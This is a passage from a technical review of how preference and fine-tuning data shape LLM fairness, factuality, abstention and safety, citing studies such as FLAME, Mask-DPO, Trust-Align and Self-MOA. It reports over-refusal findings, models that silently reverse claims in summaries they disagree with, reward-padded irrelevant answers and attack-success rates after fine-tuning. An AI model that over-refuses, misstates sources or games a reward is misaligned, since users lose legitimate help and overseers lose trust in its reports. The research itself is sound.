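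Attitudes may matter more than demographics. Of the rater characteristics in *Who and What?* (2026), only whether the person was fine with seeing the comment and whether they wanted it removed predicted toxicity ratings in all three parts of the data. This explains little, though, because someone who wants a comment removed has already more or less judged it toxic.

A developer should therefore recruit raters by group mainly for texts about that group, where Orlikowski and colleagues note that earlier research found the strongest effects. Even for those texts, three members cannot represent the whole group. For other texts, adding raters will probably improve the labels more than perfectly balancing a panel of three.

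### Keeping disagreement or choosing one label

For preference pairs, keeping every vote changes what the model learns. If a share *p* of raters prefers the first response, and the model prefers it by a margin *m*, the average DPO loss is

$$-\,p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The loss is smallest when σ(*m*) = *p*, where *m* is the margin and *p* is the share of votes for the preferred response. If that response gets seven votes out of ten, training pushes the margin towards 0.85 and no further. A majority vote sets *p* to 1, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and training treats a disputed pair like a unanimous one. The moral case for keeping the votes is that it preserves the views of a minority that is always outvoted.

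In practice, models do not always learn to have weaker preferences when raters disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models preferred one response about as strongly in disputed pairs as in undisputed ones, even after training on every rater's label. The formula relies on the model being able to tell which pairs people will dispute, which seems to be difficult. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, models trained on soft labels were only slightly better than a simple word-count method at identifying which comments had divided the raters.

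For hate speech, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that soft labels gave no significant improvement over majority labels on any type of disputed post. Predicting each rater separately and averaging the predictions did worst on these posts. The paper attributes the suppression of minority views to majority voting, but its results show that keeping the individual votes is not enough to restore those views.

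One practical reason to use a single label is that a chatbot must either answer a request or refuse it. If raters split 70 to 30 in favor of refusing, a model that gives dangerous instructions 30% of the time is not a fair compromise. A single label is also easier to audit, and some disagreement comes from carelessness. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, rushing or giving uniform answers.

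Instead of taking a majority vote, developers can produce a single label by writing guidelines and training raters to follow them, which is often cheaper than recruiting a diverse crowd. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on AI-generated images. Black raters' scores agreed least with those of the rest of the crowd. They were not the group that agreed least with guideline-trained raters, possibly because the guidelines covered harms to marginalized groups that the crowd tended to overlook. But small increases in severity, as the guidelines defined it, matched the scores of Latino and East Asian raters worst, so the guidelines had blind spots too.

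A sensible compromise is to store every rating, along with what the raters agreed to disclose about themselves, and merge the ratings only when building the training set. The developer can then use a strict rule for dangerous requests and an average for matters of tone, and can change either rule without paying for new ratings. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) proposes saving money on ratings by having a model label everything and collecting human ratings mainly from the groups whose judgments it predicts worst. The method cannot distinguish the model's misunderstanding of a group from disagreement among the group's members, so part of the budget may go to disagreements that more ratings cannot resolve.

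## Data for truthfulness

Labels for truthfulness can come from evidence instead of opinion. Raters can reasonably disagree about whether a joke is offensive, but a claim about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born can be checked. Software can do much of this checking, which is slow by hand. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate of about nine minutes for a person to check one machine-written biography. They automated the process, and later researchers have mostly kept their procedure while changing individual steps.

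### From sampled responses to preference pairs

The basic procedure needs only a list of prompts, with no model answers:

1. Collect prompts that call for facts, such as a request for a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the target model.
3. Have a language model split each response into atomic claims. "Yo-Yo Ma, born in 1951 in Paris" contains two, one about the year and one about the place.
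4. Score each claim and average the scores over the response.
5. Compare the responses to each prompt two at a time. Mark the one with the higher average as chosen and the other as rejected, and drop ties.
6. Fine-tune the model on the responses with SFT, then on the pairs with DPO.

If *C*(*y*) is the set of claims in a response *y*, and *s*(*c*) is the score of a claim, the response scores

$$S(y)=\frac{1}{|C(y)|}\sum_{c\in C(y)} s(c)$$

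If a biography is scored by the fraction of its claims that are supported, one with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.75, the same as one with 18 out of 24.

Comparing every response with every other produces many pairs from few texts, because *n* responses form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao et al., 2024) sampled 10 biographies for each of 495 people, which gives up to 45 pairs per person and 22,275 in total. But each person's 45 pairs contain only ten texts, and the best biography is the chosen response in nine of those pairs. In a later experiment, Lin and colleagues compared training on all sufficiently different pairs (5,126) with training on only the best and worst response to each prompt (3,315 pairs). The resulting models were equally accurate.

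### Reference texts or the model's own confidence

Tian and colleagues scored claims in two ways. One, the reference-based score, uses FactScore, an existing tool in which a small model checks whether a Wikipedia article supports each claim. This method works only for subjects with a good article.

The other score needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, and Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times. A program groups the answers that match, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. If 14 of 20 answers to "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" are "Paris", the score is 0.7. The score is based on the idea that a model tends to answer more consistently when it has learned the fact.

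This score can be high for a false claim, because the procedure does not check whether the largest group of answers agrees with the claim. One sample biography in the paper calls Ma a flutist. If 19 of 20 answers to the question about his instrument are "cello", the false claim still scores 0.95. Comparing the claim with the most common answer would fix this, but it would not help with popular myths, which a model may repeat consistently.

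The table gives the average number of correct and false claims per response, with the percentage correct in brackets.

| Target model and task | SFT only | DPO, Wikipedia score | DPO, confidence score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-1-7B, biographies | 13.8 / 12.2 (56.8%) | 14.8 / 3.8 (81.2%) | 10.6 / 2.9 (78.3%) |
| Llama-1-7B, medical questions | 10.8 / 6.3 (63.0%) | 10.9 / 4.5 (70.7%) | 12.3 / 6.9 (64.2%) |
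| Llama-2-7B, biographies | 12.2 / 5.2 (70.1%) | 17.1 / 2.0 (89.5%) | 11.3 / 2.1 (84.6%) |
| Llama-2-7B, medical questions | 11.8 / 6.8 (63.5%) | 12.5 / 3.5 (78.3%) | 11.4 / 4.8 (70.4%) |

With the Wikipedia score, the models made fewer false claims and more correct ones, though the gain in correct claims was sometimes slight. With the confidence score, they also lost some correct claims in biographies, and Llama-1-7B made more false claims about medicine. A developer who has good reference texts is better off using them and falling back on confidence only for subjects that have none.

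FactScore both labeled the training data and measured the results, so the models could have learned to exploit its mistakes. Tian and colleagues checked for this by asking people to count the errors made by Llama-1-7B. Accuracy based on these human counts rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions, so most of the improvement was real.

### Noisy fact-checkers

Automatic checkers are still far from reliable. Lin and colleagues ranked responses by the number of errors their checker found and compared this with a ranking based on human annotations. The correlation was only 0.34, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It fell to 0.25 when the checker judged whole sentences, which supports splitting sentences into claims.

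One remedy for imperfect factuality checkers is to use two and keep only the preference pairs on which they agree. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) applies this method to one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. One checker used embeddings to compare the meaning of the summary and the source, and the other tested whether the source implied the summary. They disagreed on 27–37% of pairs. Dropping those pairs improved the final factuality score in 11 of 16 combinations of model, dataset and sampling method, and lowered it in the other 5.

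Ye and colleagues also made the two summaries in each pair nearly identical in wording, so that a factual difference would stand out. Training on these pairs raised the factuality score of BART, a small, older model, from 61.9 to 86.6 on news summaries, while training on pairs with little wording in common raised it only to 72.0. Llama-3.2-3B started at 86.1 and gained just 2.6 points. These scores measure faithfulness to the source, so a summary that repeats a false statement from the article counts as correct.

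### Training on facts the model does not know

Developers could also get more accurate training responses by letting the model look up information while writing. In a small experiment with Llama-2-7B, Lin and colleagues gave the model Wikipedia passages when it wrote the training biographies, but not when they tested it.

| Training of Llama-2-7B | Accuracy | Correct / false claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
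| None | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| None, with passages at test time | 55.4% | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with passages | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, its own biographies ranked by FactScore | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies written with passages as chosen, its own as rejected | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

The models trained on the more accurate biographies were less accurate. Lin and colleagues think this is because those biographies contained facts that the model did not know. If a demonstration gives the exact birth date of an obscure actor, the model may or may not memorize that date, but it can learn to state exact dates for other people whether or not it knows them.

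This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The loss from SFT was only 2.2 points. The much larger loss came from DPO, where the chosen and rejected biographies also came from different setups, so the model could learn to imitate the style of text written with sources at hand. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2025) reports a similar effect with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the model saw a reference document only while writing the chosen responses, training lowered its accuracy from 49.2% to 39.4%. It also wrote more than twice as many sentences on the 177 test questions, 2,224 instead of 937. It may have learned to write long responses without the document that had helped keep them accurate.

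Other evidence does point to unknown facts as a cause. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier papers that link fine-tuning on unfamiliar knowledge to more false claims. Whichever explanation matters more, the practical advice is to generate both responses to a factual question with the target model, under the conditions in which people will use it.

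FLAME applies this advice to general fine-tuning. Its human-written dataset had 3,200 instructions. For the 1,013 that called for facts, Lin and colleagues replaced the human responses with samples from the pretrained model. They kept the human responses for the rest, such as a request for a story about a pig that goes to the moon. For DPO, they mixed ordinary preference pairs with 4,211 factuality pairs, leaving out any factuality pair whose responses differed in helpfulness by more than half a point on a five-point scale.

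The pretrained Llama-2-70B, prompted with five example biographies, wrote biographies that were 53.1% accurate. Accuracy fell to 42.3% after standard training and to 47.9% after FLAME, so FLAME recovered only about half of what standard training had lost. A judge model found the two trained versions about equally helpful.

### False sentences inside the better response

A chosen response can be partly false. Suppose three of its four sentences are true, while only one of the rejected response's four sentences is. DPO then raises the probability of the false sentence in the chosen response and lowers the probability of the true sentence in the rejected one.

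Gu and colleagues prevent this by labeling sentences instead of whole responses. The log-probability of a response is the sum over its sentences, so its gain relative to the reference model also splits into a gain *g*(*s*) for each sentence. Mask-DPO leaves the misleading sentences out of the margin:

$$m=\beta\Big[\sum_{\text{true } s \text{ in } y_w} g(s)\;-\sum_{\text{false } s \text{ in } y_l} g(s)\Big]$$

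If a chosen response has three true sentences that have each gained 1 nat of log-probability and one false sentence that has gained 2, ordinary DPO counts a total gain of 5 nats. Mask-DPO leaves out the false sentence's gain and counts 3, so the model gets no reward for making that sentence more likely. The false sentence stays in the text as context for the sentences after it.

The training data covered 8,046 questions on 2,682 topics. ANAH-v2, a model trained to detect false sentences, labeled the target model's responses. The response with the highest share of true sentences became the chosen response in a pair, and the one with the lowest share became the rejected response. A pair was useful only if the chosen response had at least one true sentence and the rejected response had at least one false sentence. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on new questions about new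 topics.

| Training | Accuracy according to ANAH-v2 | Accuracy according to FactScore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| DPO on whole responses | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

Mask-DPO scored highest on both checkers, but it beat ordinary DPO by 9.1 points on ANAH-v2 and only 2.1 on FactScore. ANAH-v2 had also labeled the training data, so the smaller figure is the safer estimate of how much the mask helps. The two checkers give very different scores even to the untrained model, so neither score is a good measure of how often its answers are true.

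Gu and colleagues also found that, for a fixed number of questions, covering more topics gave higher accuracy than asking more questions about each topic. One question on each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0% accuracy, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0%. Using responses from a different model, InternLM2-7B, gave only 59.4% with the full set of questions, which is further evidence for using on-policy responses.

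Accuracy on biographies, which were not in the training data, rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Part of the improvement came from saying less, since the average biography had fewer correct claims (12.2, down from 16.8) as well as fewer false ones (15.2, down from 31.6).

### Accurate responses tend to be shorter

A score based on the share of correct claims favors short answers. A response with a single correct claim scores 100%, while one with 45 correct claims out of 50 scores 90%. The shorter one becomes the chosen response, so the model learns to be brief as well as accurate.

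Chen and colleagues sampled 10 responses to each of about 3,000 questions and used the most accurate response to each for supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After training, the share of correct claims rose from 45.0% to 55.9% across six tests, but the number of correct claims per response fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

For DPO, they therefore matched the pairs by length. They took the pair with the largest difference in accuracy for each prompt, on two conditions:

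- The difference had to exceed 10 percentage points.
- The length of the chosen response had to be within 10% of the length of the rejected one, so a rejected response of 300 words needed a chosen one of 270 to 330.

Of about 4,000 prompts, 3,700 had a suitable pair. After SFT and DPO, accuracy reached 67.8%, and the number of correct claims recovered to 25.7. Chen and colleagues report that matching lengths helped, but they give no results without it, so it is unclear how much it helped.

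It also left another problem. GPT-4o, comparing the responses for overall helpfulness, preferred the trained model to the original only 37.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore switched to online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new responses during training and receives a reward for each. With *F* correct claims out of *T*, the reward is

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's response}]$$

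The terms reward accuracy, detail and relevance. A judge model decides the last one, and λ and μ set the weights.

| Reward | Accuracy | Correct claims | Preferred to the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

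Surprisingly, rewarding accuracy alone did not make the responses less detailed. This may be because the 1 in the formula's denominator, added to avoid division by zero, also penalizes very short answers. An answer with a single claim, if correct, scores only 0.5, while an answer with 30 correct claims out of 30 scores 0.97.

Relevance suffered instead. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law. The response was detailed and accurate but hardly answered the question. Rewarding detail made such padding worse, and only the relevance term stopped it. Developers who build fixed preference pairs can similarly check relevance before choosing a pair, as FLAME does with its helpfulness filter.

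Chen and colleagues did not have humans check these results. Summaries from the Llama model that Ye and colleagues trained had a related trade-off. They were more faithful than the original model's summaries, but a judge model preferred them in only 42–43% of comparisons, partly because they left out details.

### Answerable and unanswerable questions

Sometimes the most truthful response is to abstain. This is easiest to teach when the model has to answer from documents, because a developer can check whether the documents contain the answer. One such setting is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and passes them to the model with the question. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) built a dataset for teaching abstention in this setting, Trust-Align, in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*. The model must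 use only the retrieved documents, cite them, and abstain if they are insufficient, even if it learned the answer in pretraining.

They constructed about 19,000 preference pairs in six steps:

1. Select about 10,000 questions from three public datasets that come with known answers, favoring questions that are hard to answer without more information.
2. Retrieve 100 documents for each question and find five that together cover as much of the known answer as all 100.
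3. Test which documents support which claims in the known answer. A question counts as answerable if its documents support at least one claim.
4. Recombine the documents to get about 70,000 prompts. For the unanswerable ones, choose documents that resemble the useful ones but support none of the claims.
5. Write the chosen response. If the question is answerable, GPT-4 joins the supported claims into a natural answer, and a program adds the smallest set of citations that covers them. If not, the chosen response is a fixed apology that the documents contain no answer.
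6. Take the rejected response from the errors of a Llama-2-7B model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the source datasets, and keep the worse half of those errors.

The resemblance in step 4 matters because a model could spot documents on an unrelated topic without reading them closely. But the resemblance also makes it harder to label questions correctly as answerable or not. For example, the known answer to a question about how many state parks Virginia has is 38, and a retrieved document mentions 38 miles of the Appalachian Trail. Searching the document for "38" would wrongly mark the question as answerable, so Song and colleagues used a second model to test whether the passage supports the answer.

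The tuned Llama model made errors on about 41,000 of the 70,000 prompts. It answered 13,067 questions that it should have declined and declined 8,786 that it should have answered. Abstention is the chosen response in preference pairs built from the first kind of error and the rejected response in pairs built from the second. Other errors involved missing claims and bad citations. All the errors were ranked by severity, calculated as a weighted sum. For example, an answer that loses 0.4 for missing claims (weight 0.40) and 0.5 for redundant citations (weight 0.34) has a severity of 0.16 + 0.17 = 0.33.

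To measure abstention, they averaged two scores, one for declining unanswerable questions and one for answering answerable ones:

$$F1_{\text{GR}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(F1_{\text{ref}}+F1_{\text{ans}})$$

Each part is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on ASQA, a test in which 64% of the 948 questions are answerable from the documents:

| Version | Questions answered | Abstention score | Overall score |
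| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to abstain, no training | 1.5% | 28.6 | 39.4 |
| Trust-Align, answerable questions only | 100% | 39.2 | 59.0 |
| Trust-Align, complete | 56.4% | 65.5 | 69.2 |

The overall score also includes correctness and citation quality. The model learned to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions only when trained on the complete dataset. With an instruction alone, it declined almost every question, and when trained without unanswerable questions, it answered every one. The training data and the evaluation both used the same kind of automatic test to determine which questions were answerable, so a model could score well partly by learning that test's errors.

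### Matching "I don't know" to what the model knows

When a model has no source documents, whether it should abstain depends on what that particular model can answer correctly. A question that is too hard for a small model may be easy for a large one, so "I don't know" examples don't transfer safely between them. Training a model to answer questions beyond its knowledge encourages guessing, and training it to say "I don't know" to questions it could answer encourages it to withhold answers.

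A developer can match the examples to the target model by asking it each question several times and comparing its answers with a known correct one. If it is usually right, the training response is one of its own correct answers. If it is usually wrong, the training response is "I don't know". The threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points, and abstention earns 0. A model that is right with probability *p* should answer if

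$$p-c(1-p)>0,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

The accuracy threshold for training a model to answer a question rather than say "I don't know" depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, the threshold is 50% when a wrong answer loses 1 point and 80% when it loses 4, as it might for medical advice. A small sample of attempts can mislabel a question. With ten attempts and a threshold of five correct answers, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time still has a 17% chance of becoming an "I don't know" example.

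Preference data should include two kinds of pairs. For questions the model can answer correctly, its correct answer is chosen and "I don't know" is rejected. For questions it can't, "I don't know" is chosen and its wrong answer is rejected. With only the second kind, "I don't know" would be the better response in every pair that contains it, and the model could lower its loss by giving that response to every question.

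Claim-level scores need a special rule for abstention, because "I don't know" contains no claims to average. In the reward that Chen and colleagues use, a response without claims earns 0 for accuracy, the same as a response full of false ones, so a model has no reason to abstain. In a long answer, a model can also abstain partially by giving less detail. When asked about the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the FLAME model gave a fairly short answer, while the version with standard training wrote a detailed one with many false claims. Lin and colleagues note that other researchers in 2024 made giving less detail on unfamiliar subjects a training goal.

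Too many abstentions in the training data teach a model to withhold correct answers. "I don't know" is short and identical in every example, so a model learns to say it much more easily than it learns which facts it knows. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on the rest. After training, it abstains on 32 of the 40 it doesn't know but also on 15 of the 60 it does. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 85%, but it now gives 45 correct answers instead of 60. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, its score rises from 20 to 37 when a wrong answer loses 1 point, but falls from 52 to about 43 when a wrong answer loses only 0.2 points.

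Trust-Align had this side effect in some models. On ExpertQA, a test outside its training data, the aligned Llama-3.2-3B answered only 7.2% of the questions. The published scores imply that about 31% were answerable, so the model answered fewer than a quarter of those. Its score for correct answers was 11.7, down from 33.5 for the original model with a prompt. Its overall score still rose from 41.0 to 49.0 because its citations and abstention score improved. Developers should therefore report the share of answerable questions that the model answers correctly, alongside any combined score.

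### False premises and mistaken users

Some questions, such as "Why did Yo-Yo Ma take up the flute?", have no true answer because they rest on a false premise. Responding "I don't know" would leave the mistake uncorrected, so the chosen response should say that Ma plays the cello, then answer the question the user probably meant. If the target model makes up a reason why Ma took up the flute, that answer can be used as the rejected response.

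Each such prompt needs a counterpart with a true premise, such as a question about why Ma took up the cello. Otherwise the model can learn to contradict every question phrased this way, much as models trained without benign look-alikes learn to refuse anything framed like a jailbreak. Developers can write both versions from one verified fact, replacing a name, date or object with another of the same type to make the false one.

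Claim-level scoring can miss the most important part of these responses, which is whether they correct the false premise. A reply that describes Ma's childhood and teachers without mentioning any instrument may contain only true claims, but it leaves the user believing that Ma plays the flute. The label should therefore also depend on whether the response corrects the premise. Training on biographies may not correct popular misconceptions either. Lin and colleagues tested FLAME on TruthfulQA, using two measures of word overlap. Both measures were better for FLAME than for standard training, but they gave conflicting results on whether models were more truthful before or after DPO, so they are weak evidence.

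Some users state a mistaken view instead of building it into a question. Consistency pairs like those of Irpan and colleagues can teach a model to keep its answer when a user suggests a wrong one, but the data should also include users who are right. A model that learns to disagree with every suggestion would do well on a test where every suggestion is wrong, and its accuracy on questions without suggestions would not reveal the problem either. General preference data can also teach a model to agree with mistaken users, so a developer has to test for this again after mixing the datasets.

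Data for answering from documents can train a model to give false answers. In *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) replaced the correct answer in a document with a false one of the same type, then rewarded the model for giving the false answer and penalized it for giving the true one. In their setting, a trustworthy model reports what the document states. Before this training, the models were often uncertain between the two answers. In a multiple-choice version of the task, Vicuna-7B still gave the original answer a probability of about 25%.

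This is reasonable for a tool that summarizes contracts, which should report what the text says, but harmful for an assistant that should notice errors. A dataset can contain both kinds of example if the prompts make the difference clear, for instance by asking what the document states in one case and what is true in the other. Otherwise, nearly identical prompts would train the model toward opposite behaviors.

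## Combining the parts and checking the dataset

Developers usually want one model that is robust, fair and truthful, so they train on data for all three properties together. Parts that work well separately can interfere with each other when combined, and label errors can go unnoticed in a large mixture, so the combined dataset needs its own tests.

### Mixing data for several properties

Yang, Jin and colleagues compared ways of combining data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025). They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on ten preference datasets, first separately by type and then together. They conclude that honesty training and harmlessness training weaken each other. However, their harmlessness score averages a test of harmful requests with a test of over-refusal, and separating the two changes the picture. Higher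 is better in every column:

| Target model and training data | Honesty | Safety on harmful requests | Avoiding over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, none | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Llama, honesty only | 54.7 | 92.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama, harmlessness only | 53.3 | 92.4 | 27.9 |
| Llama, simple mix | 54.7 | 92.1 | 35.4 |
| Llama, mix without conflicting examples | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 |
| Mistral, none | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
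| Mistral, honesty only | 65.2 | 84.0 | 60.8 |
| Mistral, harmlessness only | 59.0 | 85.4 | 69.5 |
| Mistral, simple mix | 62.0 | 81.1 | 73.0 |
| Mistral, mix without conflicting examples | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |

Honesty data made both Llama and Mistral safer on harmful requests, but also made them refuse more harmless ones. Harmlessness data lowered Mistral's honesty by about 3 points but hardly affected Llama's. Mixing all the data removed most of these losses, and filtering out examples that pushed the models in conflicting directions reduced them further, especially Llama's over-refusal.

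Yang, Jin and colleagues instead prefer to train a separate model on each kind of data and merge the changes in their weights. Their best merged Llama improved on the original by an average of 15.0% across the three properties, compared with 10.2% for the best mix. About three quarters of that gain came from the harmlessness score, which rose only because the model refused less. On harmful requests, the merged model scored 89.9, slightly below the original. The researchers did not measure fairness separately.

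### Fairness against privacy

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Tug of War Within*, found a larger conflict. They fine-tuned three models on 1,000 demonstrations of how to answer questions about private information, and a judge model then rated the models' answers to new questions. The models generally handled privacy better but fairness worse. In a second experiment, the researchers added 1,000 demonstrations about fairness. These are the shares of fairness questions that the models handled appropriately when training updated all their weights:

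| Target model | Before training | Privacy data only | Privacy and fairness data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 66.8% | 36.5% | 54.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 62.3% | 52.9% | 55.7% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 55.0% | 45.1% | 40.5% |

Equal amounts of data did not restore fairness in any model, and in Vicuna the fairness data seems to have made it worse. Qian and colleagues attribute the conflict between fairness and privacy to weights that affect both. When they set a tiny number of these weights to zero instead of training the models, both fairness and privacy improved.

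Llama-2-7B-Chat became worse at fairness and privacy after training on data for both. A trade-off between the two cannot explain this, so the demonstrations themselves may also be a cause. All the responses came from BeaverTails, so they were off-policy, and imitating them may have damaged the models' existing safety training. Training on the fairness demonstrations alone would help separate these explanations. Either way, a developer cannot assume that adding data for a property will improve it.

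### Safety training against faithful summaries

Stating what is true and reporting what a source claims are both part of truthfulness, but they can conflict. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied how a model summarizes a document it disagrees with. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, identical except for the central claim, which agreed with the model's beliefs in one version and contradicted them in the other. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer.

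Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized 99.0% of the agreeable documents faithfully but only 66.7% of the others, a gap of 32.3 percentage points. All the aligned models had such a gap, and it grew most during DPO. In Tulu-3-70B, an open model, the gap was 4.2 points after SFT and 31.2 after DPO. On documents about safety or social bias, the share of summaries in which this model stated the opposite of the source without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

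To find out how much of this came from safety data, Zahraei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Tulu's data with and without its safety examples. Leaving them out narrowed the gap after DPO by 7.5 points on the safety-related documents, but by only 1.6 points overall (from 21.8 to 20.2). It also cut the model's score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4, so removing safety data is a poor remedy.

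Changing the preference pairs worked better. The researchers made faithful summaries of disputed documents the chosen responses and repeated only the DPO stage, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Prompting models to be faithful was less reliable and made 5 of 15 models worse. For one of them, Gemma-3-12B, the instruction not to add any judgment also ruled out honest disclaimers. A chosen response can avoid this problem by reporting the claim as written and then adding a correction clearly marked as the model's own.

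### Examples that are harmful only in another context

A mixture can also cause harm even when every example in it is acceptable. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 examples in which choosing by sex is normal, such as selecting animals for breeding. They asked the models about situations involving people, such as fairness at work. A judge model rated 0.6–3.4% of the answers as misaligned before fine-tuning and 29.2–51.1% afterwards.

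In a similar experiment, the models were taught to recommend sharing and keeping research data, and they then also recommended sharing and keeping app users' private data. General tests such as XSTest barely detected either problem. In the privacy experiment, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce the harm, but adding examples about users' privacy reduced it substantially.

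Bakman and colleagues deliberately wrote test questions that resembled the training examples, so the effect is probably weaker in ordinary data. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it. Filtering records one at a time therefore cannot guarantee a safe mixture. A developer also has to consider where else a behavior demonstrated in the data might appear, and test the trained model there.

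### Pairs with separate scores for helpfulness and safety

A single "chosen" label cannot show whether a response won because it was safer or because it was more helpful. Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, keep the two apart. Their method, Self-MOA, uses another model to write adversarial prompts aimed at the target model's current weaknesses and then builds preference pairs in five steps:

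1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the target model.
2. Have one judge model score their safety and another their helpfulness.
3. Drop the prompt if its responses barely differ on either score.
4. Sort the responses by helpfulness, then pair the most helpful with the least helpful, the second most helpful with the second least, and so on. Keep a pair if its scores differ by more than 0.1 in helpfulness or safety.
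5. Mark the more helpful response as chosen, and store both safety scores with the pair.

The safety scores enter through an extension of DPO called MODPO. Suppose that the total reward is a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety, with weights $w_h$ and $w_s$. Solving DPO's reward formula for helpfulness alone gives the margin

$$m=\frac{1}{w_h}\Big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]-w_s\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\Big)$$

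where *g* is the gain in log-probability, as before, and *s* is the safety score. The loss is still −log σ(*m*). Saha and colleagues set $w_h$ to 0.01 and $w_s$ to 0.99, and they leave out the division by $w_h$ because it would make the updates too large.

For example, suppose the more helpful response scores 0.2 for safety and the less helpful one 0.9. At the start of training both gains are zero, so the margin is 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.69, and the pair's weight in the update is σ(−0.69), or about 0.33. If the safety scores were swapped, so that the more helpful response was also the safer one, the weight would be about 0.67, twice as much. A pair whose chosen response is harmful still pushes the model toward that response, but less strongly.

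SafeDPO, a different method described by Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) in *Suan*, prevents this by swapping the two responses if the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, and dropping the pair if both are unsafe. In tests on models from eight families, SafeDPO and ordinary DPO gave the best protection against harmful requests, but both increased over-refusal and made the answers less useful. A dataset with separate safety labels therefore still needs benign requests that look harmful.

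Saha and colleagues tested Self-MOA on four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, after removing the models' existing safety training. Safety on adversarial prompts improved by 41.2%, while helpfulness on harmless prompts fell by 4.1%. An automatic scorer rated the models 17.1% safer than versions trained on about 70,000 human-labelled pairs, although Self-MOA used a sixth to an eleventh as much data. Human raters put that advantage at 7.9%. Removing the safety training beforehand makes the 41.2% gain look large, and the results may be quite different for a model that already refuses harmful requests well.

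### How later fine-tuning erodes the gains

Companies often fine-tune a finished model again for their own field. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) measures the effect on three small models, using data from healthcare, law and finance. The losses were modest but varied a lot between models. Gemma-2-2B lost 10–13% of its TruthfulQA score after training on healthcare or finance, while Llama-3.2-1B improved slightly after training on law or finance. In these two safety-aligned models, attack success rate rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest increase was for Gemma on healthcare, from 1.5% to 11.8%.

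The usual remedy is replay, or mixing some safety data into the new training set. Here, replay raised attack success by another 9.6 points on average and by 45 points for Gemma on healthcare. The replayed examples were chosen replies from HH, most of which are helpful answers rather than refusals. Training Gemma on such replies alone raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 24.5%, so training on the safety data made the model more likely to comply with attacks.

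*GR-SAP* (2026), which replays synthetic safety data, had better results. When this data made up 10% of the mixture, OLMo 2's harmfulness score on WildJailbreak after mathematics training fell from 2.94% to 1.67%. But at a share of about 30%, Llama 3's score rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. Paramkusham's replay share for healthcare was also 30%, which may have contributed to the bad result there. A developer who uses replay should check that the examples contain actual refusals, start with a small share, and retest the model after training.

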